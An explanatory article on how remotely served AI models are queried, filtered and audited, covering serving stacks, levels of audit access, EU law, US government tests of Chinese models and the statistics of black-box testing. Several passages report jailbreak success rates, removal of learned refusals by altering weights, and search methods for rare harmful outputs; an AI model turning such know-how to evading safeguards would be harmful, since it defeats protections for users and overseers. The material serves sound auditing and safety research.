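# Remote AI services and the auditing of models one does not host

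## How a model on one computer answers questions from another

An AI model is a function, produced by training, that takes in text, images or sound and returns an output. Its architecture (the plan of the calculation) and its weights (the numbers learned in training) determine what the function does. Neither has to be on the user's computer, and most people who use AI use it remotely. A chat app on a phone sends the question over the internet to a data centre, which runs the model and sends back the answer.

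A model on one computer can answer questions from another because only the input and the output need to travel between them. A fifty-word question takes up about three hundred bytes. By contrast, a model that Amazon launched on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill more than a terabyte, almost four billion times the size of the question, and the machines that run the model need a comparable amount of fast memory.

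A model's developer trains it, and its provider runs it as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, are often both, while Amazon also provides models that other companies developed. A provider publishes an API (application programming interface), the rules for sending requests, and an endpoint, the network address that receives them. A model is resident on a machine that runs it and accessible to a machine that can only query it. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to examine the model.

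### The path of one request

Suppose a travel company's booking program asks a fictional model, Heron 2, for a greeting in Portuguese. The values below are invented, but the visible fields resemble those in Anthropic's *Create a Message* and OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the companies' reference pages for programmers.

| Stage | In the example | Does the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request: model | heron-2 | Yes |
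| Request: customer's system prompt | Give the translation only. | Yes |
| Request: message | Translate "good morning" into Portuguese. | Yes |
| Request: output limit | 50 tokens | Yes |
| Choice of server | Pool 7, Oregon | No, though some providers report a region |
| Provider's added text | Today's date, a rule on style | No |
| Input filter | Risk score 0.01, passes | Only if the filter declines |
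| Split into tokens | 24 tokens | The count only |
| Batching | Runs beside 31 other requests | No |
| Sampling | "Bom" 93%, "Olá" 4%, the rest 3% | Only if the API returns probabilities |
| Output filter | Passes | Only if the filter declines |
| Log entry | Text, account, time | No |
| Reply: text | Bom dia. | Yes |
| Reply: model | heron-2 | Yes, on the provider's word |
| Reply: reason for stopping | End of turn | Yes |
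| Reply: usage | 24 tokens in, 3 out | Yes |
| Reply: request ID | req-0417 | Yes |

The order of the middle steps differs from one provider to the next, and some of them overlap.

A client program, which may be an app, a script or a company's own server, puts the question into a structured message and attaches a credential. The credential is usually an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through the Claude API. According to its *API overview*, each request must carry an API version and may not exceed 128 megabytes, and each account has limits on requests per minute, tokens per minute and monthly spending. The client then sends the message over the internet in encrypted form.

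The basic interface is stateless. Anthropic's *Messages examples* states that the client always sends the full conversation. A chatbot that seems to remember the last question has therefore received it again with the new one. The client can also make up the model's earlier answers. Newer options let the server store the conversation instead.

At the data centre, a router picks a group of servers. Customers rarely notice this step, but it can affect the answers they get. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a fault that began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so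 a customer whose first message went to the wrong server tended to stay there, while others noticed nothing wrong.

The system prompt comes next. This text tells the model how to behave and usually precedes the user's message. The customer can write one, and the provider can add another that the customer never sees. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) reserves the right to insert system messages and warns that developers who use its API "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of them. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other matters.

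The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found evidence that GPT-5 receives a system prompt that API users cannot see. Through the API, he asked for the current date without supplying it, and GPT-5 gave the right one. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the right date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user had got GPT-5 to output what looked like the full hidden prompt, including a setting of 3 for the length of answers. Willison could not confirm that text, though GPT-5 put its own setting at "about 3/10" when he asked. The correct date is good evidence that something added to his input before the model received it. The rest is weaker evidence because it depends on the model's account of its own instructions.

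According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's consumer apps also put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core text, which is used in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which it does not publish. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, so someone who tests Claude through the API is not testing exactly what app users get.

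Filters check the text going into and out of the model. They are often classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can decline a request before the model has written anything or stop an answer partway through. The customer gets an ordinary reply with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually a category, such as cyber or biological harm. Another category covers requests that the model write out its internal reasoning. Harmless work can also trigger the classifiers.

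Customers can arrange for a second Claude model to answer requests that the first model's classifiers decline. A field in the reply identifies the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the conversation may go straight to the second model. An evaluator who overlooked the field would credit one model with another's answers. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

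Text that passes the input filter is split into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, with its own number. These numbers go to accelerators, chips built for the large amounts of arithmetic that neural networks need. Fetching the model's weights from memory takes much of the time, but one fetch can serve many requests, so the provider processes requests in batches. A large model does not fit on one chip, so Anthropic spreads each of its large models over tens of chips or more.

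The model's output at each step is a score for every token in its vocabulary. Writing zᵢ for the score of token i, the server turns scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that OpenAI lets customers vary between 0 and 2 on models that support it. Take two candidate tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 94 to 6, and at T = 2 it becomes 67 to 33. As T approaches 0 the likeliest token always wins. Many services also discard the tail: under top-p sampling the server keeps only the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic. It draws one token at random from those left, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the answer hits its length limit. The same question can therefore bring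 different answers on different days with nothing changed at the provider's end.

Some APIs return text along with log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. OpenAI's API can list up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, but customers mostly do not receive it. OpenAI says it withholds this reasoning because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules for answers and because competitors could learn from it.

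After the output filter runs, the provider logs the exchange, counts the tokens and charges for them. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers may look at customers' logged conversations, and the company gives this as one reason it took so long to find the faults of August 2025. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those in the biology category, even when the model has produced no output. It does this to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

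### One name, many copies

A popular model's name in an API refers to many copies running at once, in several data centres and sometimes on different kinds of hardware, rather than to a single machine. In 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sold it through its own API and Amazon's and Google's clouds. By late 2026 Anthropic listed five cloud versions besides its own API. It operates three of them itself, and the cloud companies operate the other two.

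Anthropic holds the copies to what it calls strict equivalence standards, but they can still behave differently. On August 25, 2025, a misconfiguration reached the Google-made chips behind Anthropic's own API. It occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, so the response to an English question could include a Thai word. Customers who used the same models through other companies' clouds were not affected. A separate fault, in the software that translates the model's code for those chips, appeared only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, and it investigated because of a growing number of user complaints.

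None of these faults lay in the weights. The customer reaches the weights only through the serving stack, which is everything else between the request and the answer: system prompts, filters, router, sampling settings and cache. When an answer changes, the cause may be any part of the stack, or the provider may have put a different model behind the same name, and the customer cannot separate these causes from outside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who can only send queries cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. If a service refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a classifier in front of the model, which might answer if the classifier were removed.

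### From time-sharing to agents

People used distant computers long before they used distant models. In the early 1960s, engineers at MIT and elsewhere built time-sharing systems, which let many people at separate terminals work on one large machine. By the early 1980s, researchers at Xerox had developed a practical form of the remote procedure call, which lets a program run a function on another machine almost as if it were local. A request to an AI service is essentially a remote procedure call to a very large function, the model.

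Companies began to sell machine learning this way around 2010. AlchemyAPI, a firm in Denver, opened an interface for analysing text in 2009 and at one point handled more than three billion calls a month; IBM bought it in 2015. Google and Amazon let customers upload data, train a model on it in the cloud and pay for its predictions. Most of these services did only one kind of job, but in June 2020 OpenAI offered its GPT-3 family of language models through a general "text in, text out" interface, at first only to approved customers (OpenAI, 2020).

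Cloud marketplaces followed, including Amazon's Bedrock, which has been open to all customers since September 2023 and offers models from several companies through one API. Even Ergo, whose weights Amazon has made public, was first available there. Much of the traffic now comes from agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its answers by running code or browsing the web. An agent program may run on a user's laptop while every decision it carries out comes from a model in a data centre. Anthropic also rents out working environments for agents, which it runs in its own cloud.

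### Why companies serve models without releasing them

OpenAI gave three reasons in 2020 for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. Sales would pay for research. The models were so large that few outside big companies could have run them. An API also let the company respond to misuse by cutting off a customer's access, which it could not do once the model was published.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, developed the third reason into a general approach. He argued that a model is both information (a file that people can copy and inspect) and a tool that does work. An API separates the two, so users get the tool without the information they would need to rebuild it. Shevlane calls this approach structured access. It combines controls on use (who may ask, for what purpose, how often) with controls on modification and reproduction, which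 stop users from removing the use controls by retraining or copying the model.

He argues against relying on selective publication because it leaves people knowing either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers met this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They released the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could use the model without restriction. A provider who keeps the weights can control use more finely, watch how customers behave and change the rules later. This protection is incomplete, because a customer can train an imitation on the model's answers, an attack known as model stealing. Providers can limit it by capping the number of queries.

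Shevlane addresses the objection that this arrangement concentrates power in developers' hands. He replies that governments or civil society bodies could set the terms of access, and that open release gives each user freedom to act but no say in how others use the technology. He also doubts that the weak gain most when a powerful tool becomes common. Handcuffs are easy to buy, for example, but their availability has not spread the power to arrest people. His first reply depends on institutions that his chapter proposes and that did not yet exist, and later events support the worry about commercial motives. In 2026, Anthropic's classifiers can decline requests for help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict, as well as requests involving cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that benign machine-learning work can also trigger the filter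 for competing models.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still allow some outside inspection. Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results.

### Audits and levels of access

An audit is a structured examination of an AI system against stated criteria by someone other than its maker. What auditors can find depends heavily on what they can access. Casper and colleagues classify kinds of access using terms from software testing and security.

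An auditor with black-box access can only choose inputs and see outputs. This is enough to run test questions and to search by trial and error for prompts that get around the safeguards. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. OpenAI's ordinary customers have a little grey-box access because they can request log probabilities.

White-box access lets an auditor see the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (how the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly), and also fine-tune the model, or train it further. The auditor can then copy the weights too, which may well be reason enough for a developer to refuse. Casper and colleagues therefore describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface that prevents the weights from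 being copied. They class this as grey-box access that is very close to white-box.

Outside-the-box access covers information about the system's history and surroundings: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, and the results of the developer's internal tests. It is separate from the other levels of access because an auditor could read all of this without querying the model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the outside audits that leading developers had voluntarily allowed had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a few documents such as model cards, the short summaries that developers publish with their models.

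## Models that are resident on a machine and models that are only accessible to it

"Resident" and "accessible" describe a relation between a model and a machine. The same copy of Claude is resident on the servers that store and run its weights, and accessible to a customer's laptop that can only query it over a network. Servers that split one large model between them count as a single machine here. A copy of the weights that is stored on a disk but not run is neither resident nor accessible.

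A rough test is to unplug the network cable. A resident model keeps answering and an accessible one stops.

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) draw a similar line between in-house and remote models. In their remote setting, a user sends an input and receives a decision, learns nothing about the architecture, weights or training data, and has no reason to trust whoever operates the server. They note that common methods for explaining a model's decisions assume an unlimited supply of queries, which suits a designer studying her own model better than an outsider. They use "remote" to mean that the model is elsewhere, that its internals are hidden and that another party controls it. These conditions often occur together, but an auditor needs to know which hold in a given case.

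### Four properties that usually go together

Location is the simplest property. The weights sit on some disk, in some building, in some country.

Whoever decides what the machine does with a model's weights controls its execution. That party chooses the system prompt, filters and sampling settings, caps the number of queries, and keeps the logs. It can also see every question, so an auditor who sends unpublished test questions to a provider's API gives the provider a copy of them.

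Inspecting a model means reading its weights, activations and gradients. The party that controls execution can usually do this, but so can an auditor with the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe, even though the developer still stores and runs the model.

The last property is the ability to keep the version fixed, so that someone can repeat a test next year on the same model with the same settings. Some providers sell dated versions and promise not to change their weights, but answers can get worse even when the weights stay the same, as happened with Anthropic's faults of August 2025. The provider can also retire a dated version. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists a base that "providers can't change or deprecate" among the benefits of open-weight models.

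In the two most familiar arrangements, one party has all four properties. A laboratory that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server has them all, while a customer of a closed model has none. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can run outside the developer's app or API.

A developer can let others run a remote-only model on their own machines by publishing its weights, and some developers now launch a model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. When its competitor Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 that August, it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until the weights came out, outsiders could at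 most query the model. A developer cannot undo the release of weights because it has no way to recall the copies.

### Cases that split the properties

The first two rows of the table are the familiar arrangements. In the others, at least one property has gone its own way.

| Case | Where the weights are | Who controls execution | Who can inspect the inside | Who can hold the version fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
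| Closed model behind its provider's API | Provider's data centre | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Open-weight model on the auditor's own server | Auditor's premises | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor |
| Auditor's copy on a rented cloud server | Cloud company's data centre | Auditor, while the rental lasts | Auditor | Auditor |
| Sealed appliance, or encrypted model on a device | Customer's premises | Customer chooses the inputs; maker chose the software | Maker | Customer, if the device allows updates to be refused |
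| Phone that passes hard requests to the cloud | Small model on the phone, large one in a data centre | Mostly the phone's maker | Maker | Mostly the maker |
| Open-weight model bought from a third-party host | Host's data centre | Host | Host; anyone can inspect a downloaded copy | Host for the service, auditor for the copy |
| Agent program on a laptop, model elsewhere | Provider's data centre | User for the program, provider for the model | Provider | User for the program, provider for the model |

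Renting a server is common because the best open-weight models are so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte each, they would nearly fill the memory of twenty NVIDIA H200s, data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. Few auditors own such a machine, but they can rent one. The model is then resident on the rented server and only accessible to the auditor's laptop, but the auditor still chooses the software, reads the activations and keeps the model file. The cloud company could shut the server down, but the auditor could then load the same file elsewhere. The company could also in principle read the server's memory, though secure hardware is meant to prevent this.

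A sealed appliance can hold a resident model that its owner cannot inspect. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic machine whose model stays encrypted except inside a protected chip. The hospital's auditor can disconnect the machine from the network and run unlimited queries with nobody monitoring them, but cannot read the model's weights. This is still black-box access, though with unusually few restrictions. The protection may be imperfect, since the key has to be somewhere in the machine, but extracting it could take great effort and breach the contract.

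If a phone runs a small model itself and passes hard requests to a large one in the cloud, the model that answers can change from one request to the next. An auditor can isolate the small model by putting the phone in flight mode, but has no equally simple way to isolate the large one, because the phone's software decides which requests to pass on. Suppose the small model gets 60% of test questions right, the large one gets 90%, and a third of the questions go to the cloud. If that third is no harder or easier than the rest, the auditor measures 70%, which is not the accuracy of either model. An update that sent half the questions to the cloud would raise the score to 75% without changing either model.

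When a third party hosts an open-weight model, an auditor can examine the published weights in detail, but the findings apply to the service only if the host runs those weights with similar settings. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a host can save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed version of the right one, without telling customers. The host also decides how much information customers receive about the model's outputs. Their survey found that in March 2025, among services selling access to open models, DeepSeek's own API returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens at each position, Together.ai returned them for one token, and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

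An agent on a laptop can look like a resident AI even when its model runs on a remote server, because the program, the files it works on and the record of its actions are all on the laptop. An auditor can read the program's code and log every request it sends, which gives useful evidence of what the program sent to the model and what it did with the reply. But if the agent deletes the wrong folder, the auditor cannot inspect the inside of the model behind that decision from the laptop.

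### Does location matter to an auditor?

Comparing a rented server with a sealed appliance suggests that a model's physical location matters little to an audit. An auditor can fine-tune a model on a rented server a thousand miles away, remove a filter to see what changes, and repeat the whole test in a year. With a sealed appliance in the same room, the auditor can only query the model. Moving the rented server from Virginia to Frankfurt would not change any of the findings. The appliance does allow unlimited and unobserved queries, unlike an ordinary API, but only because the auditor controls when and how the machine runs. If it reported every query to its maker, it would offer no privacy and few other advantages, even in the same room.

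The strongest argument for distinguishing resident models from remotely accessible ones concerns providers who do not cooperate. Courts and police can act most easily on people and objects in their own territory. If investigators seize a server that holds a model, they may get the weights, which their experts can study without the provider's help. If they seize a laptop running an agent that calls a remote model, they get prompts, logs and perhaps an API key. They still depend on the provider for access to the model itself and, if the provider is abroad, on a foreign court. Location also affects whose orders the operator must obey. A government can compel a company on its territory to hand over customers' questions or to cut off customers in another country.

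Auditors of a remote model also have to worry that the provider may withdraw or change the service. AISI lists user access controls and the ability to withdraw a model among the safety measures that closed developers keep and open-weight developers permanently give up. A provider that used either measure could end an audit halfway through.

The risk of losing access to a model depends less on its location than it seems. An auditor with a copy on a rented server is safe from withdrawal, while a sealed appliance that needs an online licence check could stop working on its owner's premises. Jurisdiction and seizure are stronger reasons to care about location. They matter most to a court or regulator, because location helps decide whether anyone can be forced to give up control of the model or allow inspection. An auditor who has the developer's consent, or who can download the weights, already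 has the access that legal force would provide.

### How EU law treats the difference

Duties under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly depend on the market a model reaches, not where it runs. Recital 97 lists several ways to place a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the market: libraries, APIs, direct download and physical copy. A company that only lets Europeans query its model has therefore placed it on the market, as has one that sends them the weights on a disk. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the Act's articles.

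Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. For AI systems, meaning a model together with the interface and other parts that make it usable, the article also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. For example, the Act can apply to a firm in Singapore that screens job applications on its own servers and sends only the scores to an employer in Lyon, even though no machine in Europe stores or queries the model.

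The Act does make some distinctions based on access. Article 53 exempts providers from certain documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, unless the model poses systemic risk. Recital 97 also excludes a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Moonshot makes a similar distinction in its Kimi K3 licence, for commercial reasons. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that some businesses selling hosted access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, while internal use does not require one.

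Article 54 requires most providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it before they place a general-purpose model on the market. This formally solves the jurisdiction problem by giving the authorities someone within reach to answer for the model. Enforcement is harder, because the weights may still be on another continent.

### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. NIST calls it CAISSI in its latest notices. CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models either by querying the developer's service or by downloading the weights and running them itself. The second option is not available for closed American models.

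NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises its first large comparison, published in September 2025. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since the other three were closed.

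CAISI tested its own copy of DeepSeek's V3.1. On one set of questions, the model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Ticong infers that the bias is in the model itself and does not come from a filter that DeepSeek adds to its service. The inference is sound because CAISI's copy did not pass through that service. If CAISI had received the same answers through DeepSeek's API, it could not have ruled out either explanation.

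Results on safeguards are harder to interpret, because a gap between models may come partly from the services around them, depending on how the test was set up. NIST reports, for example, that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models.

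CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI accessed the models it tested. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used APIs to access OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It did not query the APIs of Z.ai, DeepSeek or any third-party host, and it warns that results there could differ, especially for security and safeguards.

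CAISI measured the American models' capabilities on versions that the public cannot get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. It measured their safeguards on the public versions, which keep that layer, including any specialised classifiers. The Chinese models had only the refusals they had learned in training, as they would if a user downloaded and ran them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working exploits of software flaws.

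The safeguard tests therefore compared bare Chinese models with complete American services. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, or for an official worried that criminals might download it. It is a poor guide to what a customer of Z.ai's API would find, since Z.ai may add its own filters.

Because CAISI ran the model itself, it also had to make decisions that a provider normally makes. It chose a compressed 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor a mistake in the set-up had weakened the model. Prompt wording also affected scores, which fell by 5 to 10% without a format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

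Because CAISI had the weights, it could have done more than prompt the model. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its learned refusals by altering the weights, so CAISI treats its results from prompting alone as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It did not test any altered versions. Its published results come from prompts and answers, which an API could also have supplied, rather than from inspecting the model's internals. The downloaded copy did give CAISI control over the test conditions and a fixed version that others can test again.

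Running its own copy of a model also let CAISI keep test tasks from the developer. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results indicated a gap of about two months. CAISI's tests included PortBench, an unpublished set of programming tasks. DeepSeek did not receive those tasks because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself, but the makers of the closed American models did because CAISI tested their models over APIs. The private copy did not help CAISI compare prices, so it used DeepSeek's published token prices to calculate that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

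Testing can be limited when a model's weights are not yet available, as it was for Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not say who hosted it. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. But its overall cyber rating was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once it could download the weights.

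## How much a given number of queries can show

An auditor with black-box access can test only some of the inputs a model might receive. How much the auditor can infer about the rest depends on how they choose the test inputs and how failures are spread across all possible inputs. A few hundred queries can answer some questions, but others would take more queries than anyone could send.

### Estimating a failure rate

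Queries are well suited to measuring how often something happens. Suppose an auditor draws m inputs at random from a large collection, sends each to the model and marks each answer as a failure or not. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the failure rate in the sample differs from the rate in the whole collection by more than t is at most

2 exp(−2mt²)

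An auditor needs 738 queries to estimate a rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within one point. These numbers do not depend on the size of the model or the collection, and the auditor does not need to know how the model works.

The guarantee covers only the collection the inputs came from. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most safety evaluations give limited evidence of how often a behaviour will occur in use, because they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative and are usually recognisable as tests. Their remedy is to take de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keep the beginning of each and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI announced this method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).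 Outside evaluators generally cannot do the same because the conversations are private, so OpenAI has explored whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can measure the effect of a single feature by changing it and keeping the rest of the input the same. Suppose a model screens job applications, and an auditor sends it 1,000 applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model accepts 500 with the man's name and 470 with the woman's. If these were two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

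Because the applications come in pairs, the auditor can ignore the 940 pairs in which both applications got the same decision. In the other 60, the model accepted only the man 45 times and only the woman 15 times. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 audits. Randomness in the model's answers would also flip some decisions, but about equally in both directions. The auditor can therefore conclude, without seeing inside the model, that the name affected the decisions.

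A paired test covers only the features the auditor thought to vary, and its inputs may be artificial. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Audit Me If You Can* that hand-written templates allow controlled comparisons but often don't closely resemble real use.

### Finding a rare failure

It takes more queries to find a rare failure than to estimate a common one. Let ε be the share of test inputs on which the model fails. One random query misses these inputs with probability 1 − ε, and m independent queries all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−mε). To find at least one failure with probability 1 − η, the auditor therefore needs about

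m = ln(1/η) / ε

queries. If the model fails on one input in 10,000 and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the problem, then ε = 0.0001, η = 0.05 and m = 2.996 / 0.0001, or about 30,000.

| Share of inputs that fail | Queries for a 95% chance of finding one | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

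By the same formula, an auditor who finds no failures in 1,000 random queries can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100,000 failures daily.

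Someone also has to recognise the failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, an auditor who collects 30,000 answers should expect about three failures. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand would add about thirty false alarms, which a person would then have to check.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

The bound assumes that a model either fails on an input or does not, but a model that samples its tokens at random may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling,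 it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 64%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed a difference between the two models.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by altering a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but an auditor who can only send queries cannot use it because it requires altering the model's activations.

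Jones and colleagues instead use small tests to forecast rare failures. For each prompt, they estimate the probability, however small, that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest on a suitable logarithmic scale and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

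That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a risk deserves more attention. It depends on test prompts and real prompts coming from the same distribution, and a line fitted to only ten points can shift with the choice of test set. Most of the experiments also used token probabilities, which many APIs do not return. The method also needs some sign of failure among the test prompts, because a prompt that the model handles perfectly every time gives no information about a different prompt on which it would fail.

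### What adaptive queries can save

An auditor can often do better than random sampling by using each answer to choose the next query. Hartmann and colleagues developed BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor) to do this for models that return a numerical score. It measures the difference in how accurately a model ranks examples from two groups. If a model scores comments for toxicity, its accuracy for a group is the probability that a random toxic comment about that group gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

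The auditor starts with a pool of about 50,000 examples whose correct labels and groups are known, and queries the model on a small first batch. BAFA then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores received so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. The auditor next queries the examples on which the two small models disagree most, since those answers should narrow the range fastest.

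The researchers first tried this on a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02, while random sampling balanced across the groups needed 5,956. They then tested GPT-4.1-mini on inferring people's occupations from short biographies, where BAFA needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748.

The savings were much smaller when the researchers accepted an error of 0.05. BAFA then needed 80 queries instead of 452 for the classifier, and 148 instead of 212 for GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT-4.1-mini comparison means little, because the model's true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045 and an auditor could have met the target by reporting no gap. BAFA's range also contained the true value less often for GPT-4.1-mini than for the classifier, probably because the small models resembled GPT-4.1-mini less. Hartmann and colleagues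 advise against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

BAFA can save queries because a model's scores on some examples help predict its scores on others. It estimates a gap that the auditor has already defined, over a pool of labelled examples, and does not search for unknown failures.

Adaptive queries can also help find rare failures if they come in degrees. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model produce extremely long outputs. Their method, RareTrap, starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth with the longest outputs. It makes small changes to these prompts, rejects any change that shortens the output below that group's cutoff, and repeats with a higher cutoff. Each round isolates the top tenth of the previous group, so three rounds reach the top thousandth.

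On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cutoff rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243. About 23% of the prompts in the last group reached the target of 6,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or 2.3 in 10,000. The search took 3,700 queries. Of the same number of random prompts, fewer than one on average would have reached the target.

This rate applies to artificial prompts, which RareTrap builds from random numbers with the help of a small language model, so it does not show how often real users would get such long outputs. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. In tests on other models, switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. The search succeeded because it could progress through intermediate results, such as an output of 1,000 tokens on the way to one of 6,000. It would have no intermediate results to follow if a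 model misbehaved only when a prompt contained one exact phrase.

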